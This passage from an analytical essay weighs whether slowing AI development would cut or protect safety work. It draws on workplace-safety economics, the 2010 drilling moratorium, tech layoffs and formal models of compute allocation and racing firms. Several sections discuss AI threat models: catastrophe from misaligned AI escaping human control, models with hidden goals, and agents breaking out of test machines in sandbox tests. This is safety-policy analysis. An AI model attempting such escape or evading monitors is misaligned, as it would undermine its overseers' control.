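The cases also provide a little evidence about conditions for restarting. The board that investigated the Columbia accident set conditions for NASA, which flew before meeting them all and nearly had the same accident again. Boeing needed a review before each increase in production, and it has added factory space to keep its new checks. The panel that assessed NASA could only give its opinion, while the FAA could refuse Boeing permission. This suggests that somebody outside the organisation should have the power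 to delay the restart. Two cases are thin evidence for this, although it also agrees with common sense.

Five cases could not settle the matter even if their results were clearer. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and most of those combinations have no example here. People also remember these cases partly because of the disasters that came first. An organisation usually stops work after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better anyway. If a factory averages ten serious defects a year and halts production after a year with 16, it can expect about ten the next year, a fall of about 38 percent, even if the halt had no effect.

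The organisations in these cases could also wait with little risk of losing customers to competitors. NASA had no competitor for its Shuttle flights, and Microsoft's customers had few alternatives to Windows. A customer who ordered a new 737 MAX in 2026 would not receive it until the 2030s, so customers seldom switched to another manufacturer because Boeing had a slower month. According to Amodei, the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their customers can also change supplier much faster than an airline can.

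## When does a slowdown cut safety work as well?

AI companies pay for safety work out of revenue and investors' money. If a slowdown reduces either, they have less to spend. Even if they cut all spending by the same proportion, they can end up doing less safety work per capability step. The loss would be greater if managers cut safety first. Economists have tested whether managers do this by comparing companies that have plenty of money with companies that are short of it.

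### When money is short

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Some workplaces appeared more than once, which allowed comparisons of the same workplace over time. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries per hour rose the next year by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Higher injury rates did not predict higher debt later, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the borrowing.

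Cash flow had no clear link with injuries in this comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a tax break in 2004 on profits that companies brought home from abroad
- the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies with large debts about to fall due
- swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses

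In all three tests, more cash went with fewer injuries, and the estimates range from 8.4 to 11.9 percent for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. Each test has problems. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and injury trends at the companies most exposed to the credit crisis already differed from those at other companies before it began. But for the overall finding to be wrong, all three tests would have to err in the same direction by coincidence. The oil result also agrees with the finding that mines became safer when the price of another metal their owner produced went up.

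Safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Most companies don't track what they spend on it. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were later worth less, so these cuts may well be bad business. But a company that needs cash this year may make them anyway. The source of the pressure can also matter. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries increased after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pushed them to cut costs.

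*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared accidents per flight at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating profit the year before. An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when each airline is compared with itself over time. This suggests that the link probably doesn't exist only because good managers improve both profits and safety.

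The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or regulators may watch them more closely. If the same is true of AI companies, Google could probably protect its safety teams through a bad year more easily than a company waiting for its next round of investment.

However, BYU reports that a later study by its researcher Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target. The danger was greatest near the target, where a small saving could be enough to meet it. Similarly, injuries were highest at companies that barely met investors' earnings expectations. An AI company slightly behind schedule might therefore take more risks than one that has accepted a year's delay.

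### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies' job cuts in 2022 and 2023 included trust-and-safety teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content, and responsible-AI teams, which look for possible harms in AI products.

Twitter made the deepest cuts. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, partly with borrowed money, and later said he had reduced its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that the number of trust-and-safety engineers fell by 80 percent and that total trust-and-safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30 percent. The engineers were not singled out, since the company as a whole lost about the same share of its staff, but very few of them remained.

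Microsoft, by contrast, was not short of money, and its cut to ethics staff looks more like a change of priorities. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs but also investing billions in OpenAI, and a manager had told the team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had added people to similar work elsewhere.

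These cuts came just as competition over AI products was speeding up, which shows that a company can shrink its safety staff without slowing AI progress. They don't establish that companies cut safety jobs first. A fair test would look at many companies and compare the share of safety staff who lost their jobs with the share of all staff who did. The affected teams also did different work from engineers who secure test machines.

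### Fewer accidents, or fewer chances to have one?

A company that does less also has fewer opportunities for accidents. In this made-up example, an AI company cuts its monthly tests of AI agents by 40 percent and its safety work by even more.

| | Tests per month | Incidents per 100 tests | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Fewer tests, each as safe as before | 600 | 1.0 | 6 |
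| Fewer tests, with less safety work on each | 600 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Testing recovers, but safety work does not | 1,000 | 1.5 | 15 |

In the third row, the monthly total has fallen by a tenth, although each test is 50 percent more dangerous. The danger per test could rise to two-thirds above its original level before the total exceeded its old level. People outside the company care mainly about the total, since that determines how often they get hurt. The rate per test is a better guide to whether the company's engineering has improved and to what will happen when testing picks up again.

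A slowdown in training may not reduce total activity. If a company with Gan's starting split of compute moves half of its capability compute to serving customers, the compute used for customers rises by 56 percent. Incidents among customers could then increase while incidents during training fall.

Recessions offer a test on a much larger scale. Recorded workplace injuries usually fall when unemployment rises, and *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) considers two explanations. Workplaces may really become safer when people are less rushed and companies hire fewer beginners, or workers may report fewer injuries because they fear losing their jobs.

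They separated the two by comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents in 16 rich countries, since a death is harder to hide than a strained back. Their estimates imply that when the unemployment rate doubles, say from 5 to 10 percent, recorded non-fatal accidents per worker fall by about 20 percent. Fatal accidents fall by about 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Non-fatal accidents also responded less to unemployment in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where losing a job costs a worker less.

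Boone and van Ours conclude that the fall comes from reporting and not from greater safety. That may go a little too far, because deaths are rare and can have different causes from minor injuries. In American metal mines, injuries that killed or disabled workers rose with prices, so a quieter period can make some industries safer. But fear of dismissal does seem to affect reporting. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian employment records and found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to be fired later. Workers also reported fewer moderate accidents when they thought their company was likely to dismiss people.

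An AI company that lays off staff during a slowdown should distrust a fall in the number of problems its engineers report, because there may just be fewer people to report them. Layoffs affect automatic alerts less, provided the company keeps the monitors running and doesn't change what sets them off.

### What happened when deepwater drilling stopped

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. The US government suspended most deepwater drilling in May. After a court blocked that order, the government issued another in July that was due to last until the end of November. Companies could still pump oil from existing wells. This was much like a rule that stops an AI company from training new models but lets it sell the ones it has.

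*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), by several federal agencies, found that 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf in September, although many people had expected the rigs to leave and their crews to lose their jobs. The agencies estimated that, on average over the six months, about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers would be laid off or gone from the region, and that operators' spending would fall by about 40 percent. Companies kept most of their crews because skilled workers would be expensive to replace. They reassigned some of them to maintaining and upgrading equipment, but the agencies did not count how many. The companies also said they could not keep idle crews and rigs in place through a much longer halt.

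Suppliers did worse because operators still had to pay for leased rigs and so cut spending on supplies and services. The leases took about half of operators' usual spending. If half of a company's costs are fixed, a 10 percent cut in total spending means a 20 percent cut in everything else. An AI company with long chip leases would have the same problem. It might have plenty of compute for safety tests but too little money for the people who run them.

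Estimates of the wider effect on jobs varied. The agencies expected the Gulf Coast to lose 8,000 to 12,000 jobs temporarily, mostly at small businesses. *New Study* (Van Ryan, 2010), published by the oil industry's lobby group, promoted an estimate of 19,536. Resources for the Future's *What Did the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Moratorium* summarises a later analysis that found a net rise in jobs in the parts of Louisiana most dependent on oil. But BP and others were spending billions on the clean-up there, so local job figures are weak evidence of the moratorium's own effect.

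Nobody seems to have measured what companies spent on routine safety during the halt. But in July, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell pledged $1 billion for equipment to stop the flow from a blown-out well (McCulley 2010, *Majors pledge $1 billion for rapid response plan*). By October, 100 people from the four companies were designing it full-time, according to the Marine Well Containment Company (2010), which the four had set up to run the system.

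The companies had a strong reason to finish the containment system, because even after the government lifted the moratorium in October, the regulator held back deepwater permits until companies could contain a blowout. The regulator's director called this ability "the most critical missing piece" in a letter quoted in API's *Industry Meets Final Requirement for Drilling to Resume* (2011). The system passed its tests in February 2011, about seven months after the pledge. Massey (2011), the containment company's chief executive, told Congress in April that several companies relying on the system had received permits and that drilling had restarted.

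When a company can't resume profitable work until it meets a safety condition, safety work is the quickest way to restore its revenue. Managers who would normally cut the safety budget then have a reason to increase it. This is the best reply to the hypothesis that a slowdown cuts safety work as well.

The spill itself could explain some of the investment, though. BP spent more than $8 billion on response and clean-up in the first three months of the moratorium, which made $1 billion for better equipment look cheap. The new system also only limited the damage after a blowout and did nothing to prevent one. Separate rules covered prevention, including well cementing and worker training, and IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* notes that companies also had to comply with those rules to get permits. A costly halt also gives companies a reason to fight it, and offshore service companies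 had brought the lawsuit that blocked the first suspension.

### Which slowdowns threaten safety budgets at AI companies?

AI companies depend heavily on investors' expectations of growth. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares. A slowdown that disappointed investors could therefore reduce funding at several companies at once, even if their customers kept paying.

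Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year and spends $13 billion, including $6 billion on training and $0.5 billion on safety. Investors cover the remaining $3 billion. If they stop, the company has to cut $3 billion in spending or raise it elsewhere. It could halve its training budget, but managers may see the next model as their only hope of winning investors back. They would then protect training and look for savings in work that brings in no money, including safety.

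A rule that halved training at every company would instead save this company up to $3 billion, while sales continued and no rival could use the time to get ahead. The safety team could keep its whole budget. The saving would be smaller if the company had already leased the chips and couldn't use them to serve more customers. Investors who had been paying for growth might also leave, which would cause the funding problem again. Still, managers have the least reason to cut safety in this kind of slowdown, and the drilling moratorium suggests that companies with continuing sales can keep skilled staff for at least six months.

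A voluntary pause falls between these two. If it is short, the company can pay everyone from existing revenue, as Anthropic appears to be doing during its six-week delay. The pause may also hold up some safety work, as OpenAI's did in August, but the cause is limited access to models and secure machines rather than a lack of money. A long pause by one company is riskier because customers and investors can move to its rivals. The damage to safety might also be delayed. Rose linked accidents to the previous year's profits, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that the effect of debt on injuries lasted at least two years. A company could finish its pause with a larger safety team, then have to cut it the following year because of lost sales.

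Of the kinds of slowdown, a fall in funding is therefore the most likely to shrink safety budgets. It fits Grace's first sense of slowing down, in which AI progress slows in general, and it has no restart condition that could bring money back to safety. Advocates of a slowdown shouldn't rely on a collapse in AI investment to improve safety.

The other two kinds can come with a condition, and the oil case suggests how to write one. The containment system had to work in 8,000 feet of water and capture 60,000 barrels a day, so there was little room to dispute whether it had passed. A comparable condition for an AI company might be that its strongest agents attack its test environment for two weeks without reaching the internet, with outside evaluators checking the result. The company would have a strong reason to put its best engineers on the problem, although it might neglect dangers the condition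 didn't cover.

This works much better for operational safety than for alignment research. The oil companies knew roughly how to build a containment system, so spending more could get them back to work sooner. If regulators instead required proof that a model had no hidden goals, no company could currently get that proof by spending more. The halt would have no clear end, and the company would eventually have to choose between paying idle staff and letting them go, as the oil companies described.

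## What do models of compute allocation say about slowing down?

Case studies can't show how much a given delay improves safety, because too many other things change at the same time. Economists have tried to calculate the effect instead. The most detailed attempt is a set of papers that Li Gan wrote in November 2026 about the company in the earlier worked example, which gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan calculates how each way of dividing the compute changes the probability of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

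### How the model works

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Following the square-root rule, its rate of increase is

speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The company's total compute, *K*, doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(*F*) measures how much AI helps research, and it rises tenfold by the end. Progress therefore starts slowly and speeds up, with capability taking about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to reach the end.

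Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*. Each month it adds

σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)],

where *s* is safety's share of compute and σ is what a month of work achieves at the usual 5 percent. Gan measures knowledge by how much danger it removes. In the main scenario σ is 0.086, so a month of safety work at the usual share removes about 8 percent of all later danger, and a year of it removes 64 percent.

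The danger in any month is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*).

The first term is the state hazard, which comes from having the current model, and the second is the step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan sets that probability at 75 percent for full speed, which makes *H* about 1.39. Half of it is state hazard, and three-quarters of it falls in the last three months.

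In these equations, a slowdown adds months of state hazard, but the company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. Which effect is larger depends on σ, which nobody has measured.

Gan bases σ on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which thinks a government cap on each company's risk, with outside assessors, would cut the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause at the start and finds the σ that produces 40 percent. The pause adds only 0.018 of state hazard because the first model is not very dangerous, and the year of safety work cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The total hazard of 0.51 gives a probability of 40 percent.

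Gan chose σ to make a year's pause work well, so the model can't be used to prove that pauses work. It is more useful for comparing different ways of spending time and compute.

### Who should give up the compute?

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. The constant transfer from customers described earlier lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent and reduces the value of customers' services by 11.5 percent during the 18 months.

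The probability falls further if the company does most of the extra safety work early. One simple rule gives safety about 26 percent of compute for roughly the first year and then returns it to 5 percent. This lowers the probability to 52 percent with the same loss to customers. A rule that sets the shares separately for each of twelve stages of capability lowers it to 51 percent. Early work helps because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when compute is scarce and the models are still weak. "Early" refers to capability more than to the calendar. Under the twelve-stage rule, safety's share doesn't return to 5 percent until capability is halfway to its endpoint, at about month 15 of 18.

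None of these rules delays any capability. Gan also tested rules that could slow capability research, at the same total cost to customers. The best one left a probability of 50 percent, less than one percentage point better. There may be better rules than the ones the simulations found.

Slowing research does have an advantage. Per unit of compute moved, it removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the compute from customers, because existing safety work also gets more time. But customers then wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the day when capability research ends and the company can use its compute to serve them. The cheaper source depends largely on how much that day is worth to customers:

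gain from finishing = √(customers' share afterwards / customers' share before) − 1.

Under the customer-funded rule with constant shares, customers have 35 percent of compute before the end. Taking compute from capability research is better than taking it from customers if the gain is below 34 percent, which means customers would get less than 63.5 percent of compute afterwards. If the company could use all the freed compute to serve customers, they would get 95 percent and the gain would be 64 percent, so the compute should come from customers. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving them, customers would have 45 percent and the gain would be only 13 percent, so capability research should slow down too.

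The answer also depends on research's initial share of compute. When that share is above about 64 percent, taking a little away causes so little delay that slowing research gives up less in either case. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Because at least 73 percent went elsewhere, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slower capability work. This is a direct argument for a slowdown at a real company, but the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

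The value customers place on extra compute matters even more. Gan assumes that this value follows a square root, so four times the compute is worth twice as much to them. If it follows a fourth root, taking compute from research sacrifices less value, whatever happens afterwards. If it rises more nearly in proportion to compute, with an exponent of three-quarters, the compute should come from customers in both cases. Gan describes the exponent as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

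### Can a government promise a risk limit and a deadline?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a government slowing AI could guarantee both that the danger in any month stays below a limit and that no capability arrives more than a year late. The deadline is meant to keep foreign rivals from taking the lead. The limit is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

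Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times this limit, so safety work has to halve it about 5.8 times. A company that put all its compute into safety would learn 2.7 times as fast as usual and need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. The company therefore cannot keep both promises if the productivity of safety work is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times Gan's fitted value.

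Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for developing the models. In Gan's workable plan, the company devotes all its compute to safety research for 12 months, then develops each capability exactly a year later than it would have at full speed. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it to keep to the original pace, and safety research gets the rest.

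This plan fulfills both promises if the productivity of safety work is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At 0.69 times, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, Gan has neither found a plan that fulfills both promises nor proved that none exists.

The monthly limit provides little protection by itself. If the hazard stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's probability is much lower because its hazard is far below the limit most of the time.

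Together, the two papers show how much a delay can add. The figures below all assume the fitted productivity.

| Policy | Longest delay | Customer services lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Customers pay for early safety work | None | 0.4% | 51% |
| Customers pay six times as much | None | 2.2% | 30% |
| Same cost, but research may slow too | 2.8 months | 2.2% | 21% |
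| 7.5 months of safety work, then the normal path | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| 12 months of safety work, then the normal path with all spare compute in safety | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

A slowdown looks almost unnecessary in the second row only because customers give up little. In the third row they give up most of their compute, and the probability is still 30 percent. The lowest probabilities all involve delay. The two papers differ slightly in what they assume about customers after the period ends, so the losses are only roughly comparable. In this model, a company can improve the probability at little loss by moving compute, but it also has to slow down to get the probability below 10 percent.

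### Four proposals for slowing down

The AI Futures Project describes four options for slowing a leading company, and Gan tested versions of them. The first is a temporary pause in capability research, during which all compute serves customers. The second sets *compute floors*, or minimum shares of compute, such as the group's suggested 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. The third is a *research-model lag*, under which a company could use only older models to help with its research, such as those at least nine months behind its best. This resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The fourth is a *risk ceiling*, such as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

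Gan also modeled a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and tested the options under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting the settings for each set.

| Option | Setting in the main scenario | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 25% for safety, 7.7% for capability research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with freed compute going to safety | 12 months, starting at month 1.5 | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
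| Research-model lag | 21 months | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | About 1.6% per company per month | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |

The first two put more compute into safety early and lower the risk under every set of assumptions. The lag and the ceiling delay development mostly towards the end, when the model in use is already dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to help. The ceiling can still do best if safety research is productive enough. If its productivity is half the fitted value, staying under the ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter, 52 months.

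In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start, whereas the AI Futures Project wants extra time late in development, when stronger models can help with safety research. The scenario assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout and that its results never go out of date. If productivity instead triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause moves to about month 9. Waiting until then cuts the probability by 48 percentage points instead of 45, a small gain even under assumptions that favour waiting.

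### When faster progress is safer

A slowdown could also make a catastrophe more likely. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who show that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. The longer a society remains at a dangerous stage, the more likely it is to suffer a catastrophe there. Growth can also make people richer, and in this kind of model richer people value safety more relative to extra consumption.

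Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 20 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.1. The hazards sum to 0.3, which gives a 26 percent probability of catastrophe. At half the speed, the stage lasts 40 months and the probability rises to 39 percent. At twice the speed, it falls to 18 percent. The step hazard is the same in all three cases because the company takes the same steps.

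The example leaves out any safety work done along the way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, as Gan describes them, treat technology as moving along a single line at a speed that society chooses. Gan also lets a company choose the direction, by moving compute between capability and safety. The argument for speed then holds only if safety work achieves very little. Under the customer-funded rule with constant shares, slowing capability research by itself lowers the hazard as long as safety work is at least 16 percent as productive as the fitted value. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety work at that minimum removes about 1.4 percent of later danger, compared with 8 percent at the fitted value.

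If safety work achieves nothing, slowing down does harm. The compute floors then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the research-model lag raises it by 16.8. Safety work can also be too late to justify a delay. Gan compares the benefit of one more month of waiting with its cost:

net benefit = (share of later hazard that a month of work removes × hazard still to come) − hazard of waiting for a month.

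At the start of the main scenario, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which is a large benefit. It turns negative at about month 16 of 18. A government that ordered a pause only once models were plainly dangerous might therefore make things worse, unless the company also stopped using those models.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even when safety research achieves nothing. This is because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later rushes through the dangerous levels and spends less time at each. Many people fear this rush. The AI Futures Project, for example, warns that chips left unused during an international pause could make progress very fast once it ended. Gan's result depends on the assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed, so that taking a step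 twice as fast is no more dangerous overall. The evidence on hurried drug approvals and overloaded reviewers gives little reason to believe it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the danger eventually ending. Gan assumes in the main scenario that it does, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the last model remains dangerous for years, reaching it sooner mainly means that those years start earlier.

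### What rivals do to safety effort

These calculations assume a single company that follows whatever rule it is given. Several models address whether companies in a race, which make their own choices, choose less safety.

An early model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and builds on. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Precautions slow the team down, the fastest team wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that drops a precaution improves its chance of winning, which gives its rivals a reason to drop one too. This pressure to cut precautions is weaker when teams can be very capable, because precautions then reduce their speed by a smaller proportion.

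*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for this chain reaction. Players in a simplified race tended to copy their rival's choice of safe or unsafe development from the previous round, while their own previous choice had no clear effect. A game differs greatly from a company with a board and a security team, but the result suggests that restraint can spread between rivals as well as carelessness.

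*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how each firm divides scarce resources, such as staff and compute, between speed and safety. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. A slowdown that weakened competition could therefore shift resources back toward safety.

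In the same model, however, a shortage of chips or money that affects every firm doesn't reliably improve safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on the number of firms. A shortage would therefore always delay advanced AI, but in some cases it would make its arrival more dangerous. This agrees with the evidence from companies short of cash.

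*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, models how fast rival companies go when safety effort is held fixed. In the model, three racing companies finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4 percent. If a rule made each company put 25 percent of its compute into safety but did not restrict speed, the probability would be 54 percent. When only one company slows to the jointly chosen pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

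Speed limits seem far more effective than safety minimums in these figures, but the slowdown is extreme. Under the model's formula, taking 69 months requires cutting capability research from half of all compute to less than 0.1%. The calculation also leaves out customers' losses and foreign rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two rival firms might slow down without a rule requiring it. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls, and both face disaster when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. In the kind of stable outcome Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, the firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

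Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they slow down to match safety, they give up half of that growth, or 5 percentage points. Both firms gain from slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. The risk may have to be higher for this restraint to last, because each firm can still be tempted to break away. Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because the firms give up less growth. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its best model can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

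Safety does not depend on money or staff in this model, so Fudenberg and Koh can't say whether a slowdown would change spending or staffing. The model covers the case where safety effort does not respond to the pace of capability progress, and any safety gain from slowing down comes only from having more time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader and does not deliberately slow down. This follower gets about 81 percent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows as it closes the gap and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In this model, a risk ceiling or research-model lag in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's, because both rules delay the leader late in the period and let the follower catch up when models are most dangerous.

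### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent starting probability in Gan's papers is an input taken from one worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that a group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable questions. Early safety work that customers pay for removes almost half of the total hazard whether the starting probability is 75, 25, or 10 percent, lowering it to 51, 14, or 5 percent respectively.

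However, the fraction depends on σ and on the assumption that the danger ends with the period. In a variant where the danger continues afterwards, a constant rule with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. This range is a reason not to quote the 51 percent figure as a forecast.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the papers, and reports checking all of its output. Anthropic's chief executive is the best-known advocate of pacing, but this connection matters little for mathematics that anyone can check. Checking the 0.57 figure, for example, takes a few minutes with a calculator. Errors in the simulations behind the 51 percent figure would be harder to spot, so it would be useful for an independent economist to rewrite the code from the equations.

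A more basic limit of the model is that compute is its only input. The company can move a tenth of its compute to safety overnight and benefit immediately, without retraining engineers. Its staff never fall behind on alerts or skip maintenance, as people do in the models of overloaded organisations.

### From loss of control to everyday incidents

The catastrophe in Gan's analysis can happen only once, and it comes from misaligned models. An agent breaking out of a test machine is a smaller event that can happen every month, and a configuration error may be enough to cause it. Gan's probabilities therefore don't measure how many such incidents a slowdown would prevent, though some of the reasoning still applies.

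The benefits and harms of waiting can be compared for incidents too. A company might expect 20 incidents from its future models at its present standards. If a month of security work would prevent 4 percent of them, a month's delay would prevent 0.8 incidents. The delay is worthwhile if the present model causes 0.5 incidents during that month. If the work would prevent only 2 percent, the delay would prevent 0.4 incidents and do more harm than good.

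The case for early work also applies to safety repairs that last. Once engineers have isolated the test machines, every later model runs behind the same barrier, so this repair is most useful when engineers finish it before the strong models arrive. A monitor tuned to one model's behavior can go out of date, so engineers may do better to build it once they have the next model to study.

Gan assumes that the state hazard depends on how capable an AI model is but not on how much the company uses it. This fits incidents badly, because a thousand agents have more chances to misbehave than a hundred. Moving compute from customers to safety work would therefore reduce customers' exposure as well as improve the engineering. For everyday incidents, this shift is probably more beneficial than it is in Gan's model.

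Companies could also measure how productive operational safety work is, which is an advantage over the problem that Gan studied. Suppose a company's strongest agents escape in 40 of 1,000 attempts, and after a month of repairs they escape in 30. The repairs removed a quarter of the danger, at least for this kind of attack. If the company's next model then escapes in 35 of 1,000 attempts from the repaired machines and 50 from the old ones, the repairs are removing 30 percent of the danger, so they work at least as well as before. With a few such measurements, a company could use its own data instead of the forecasters' judgement to work out whether another month's delay would be worthwhile.
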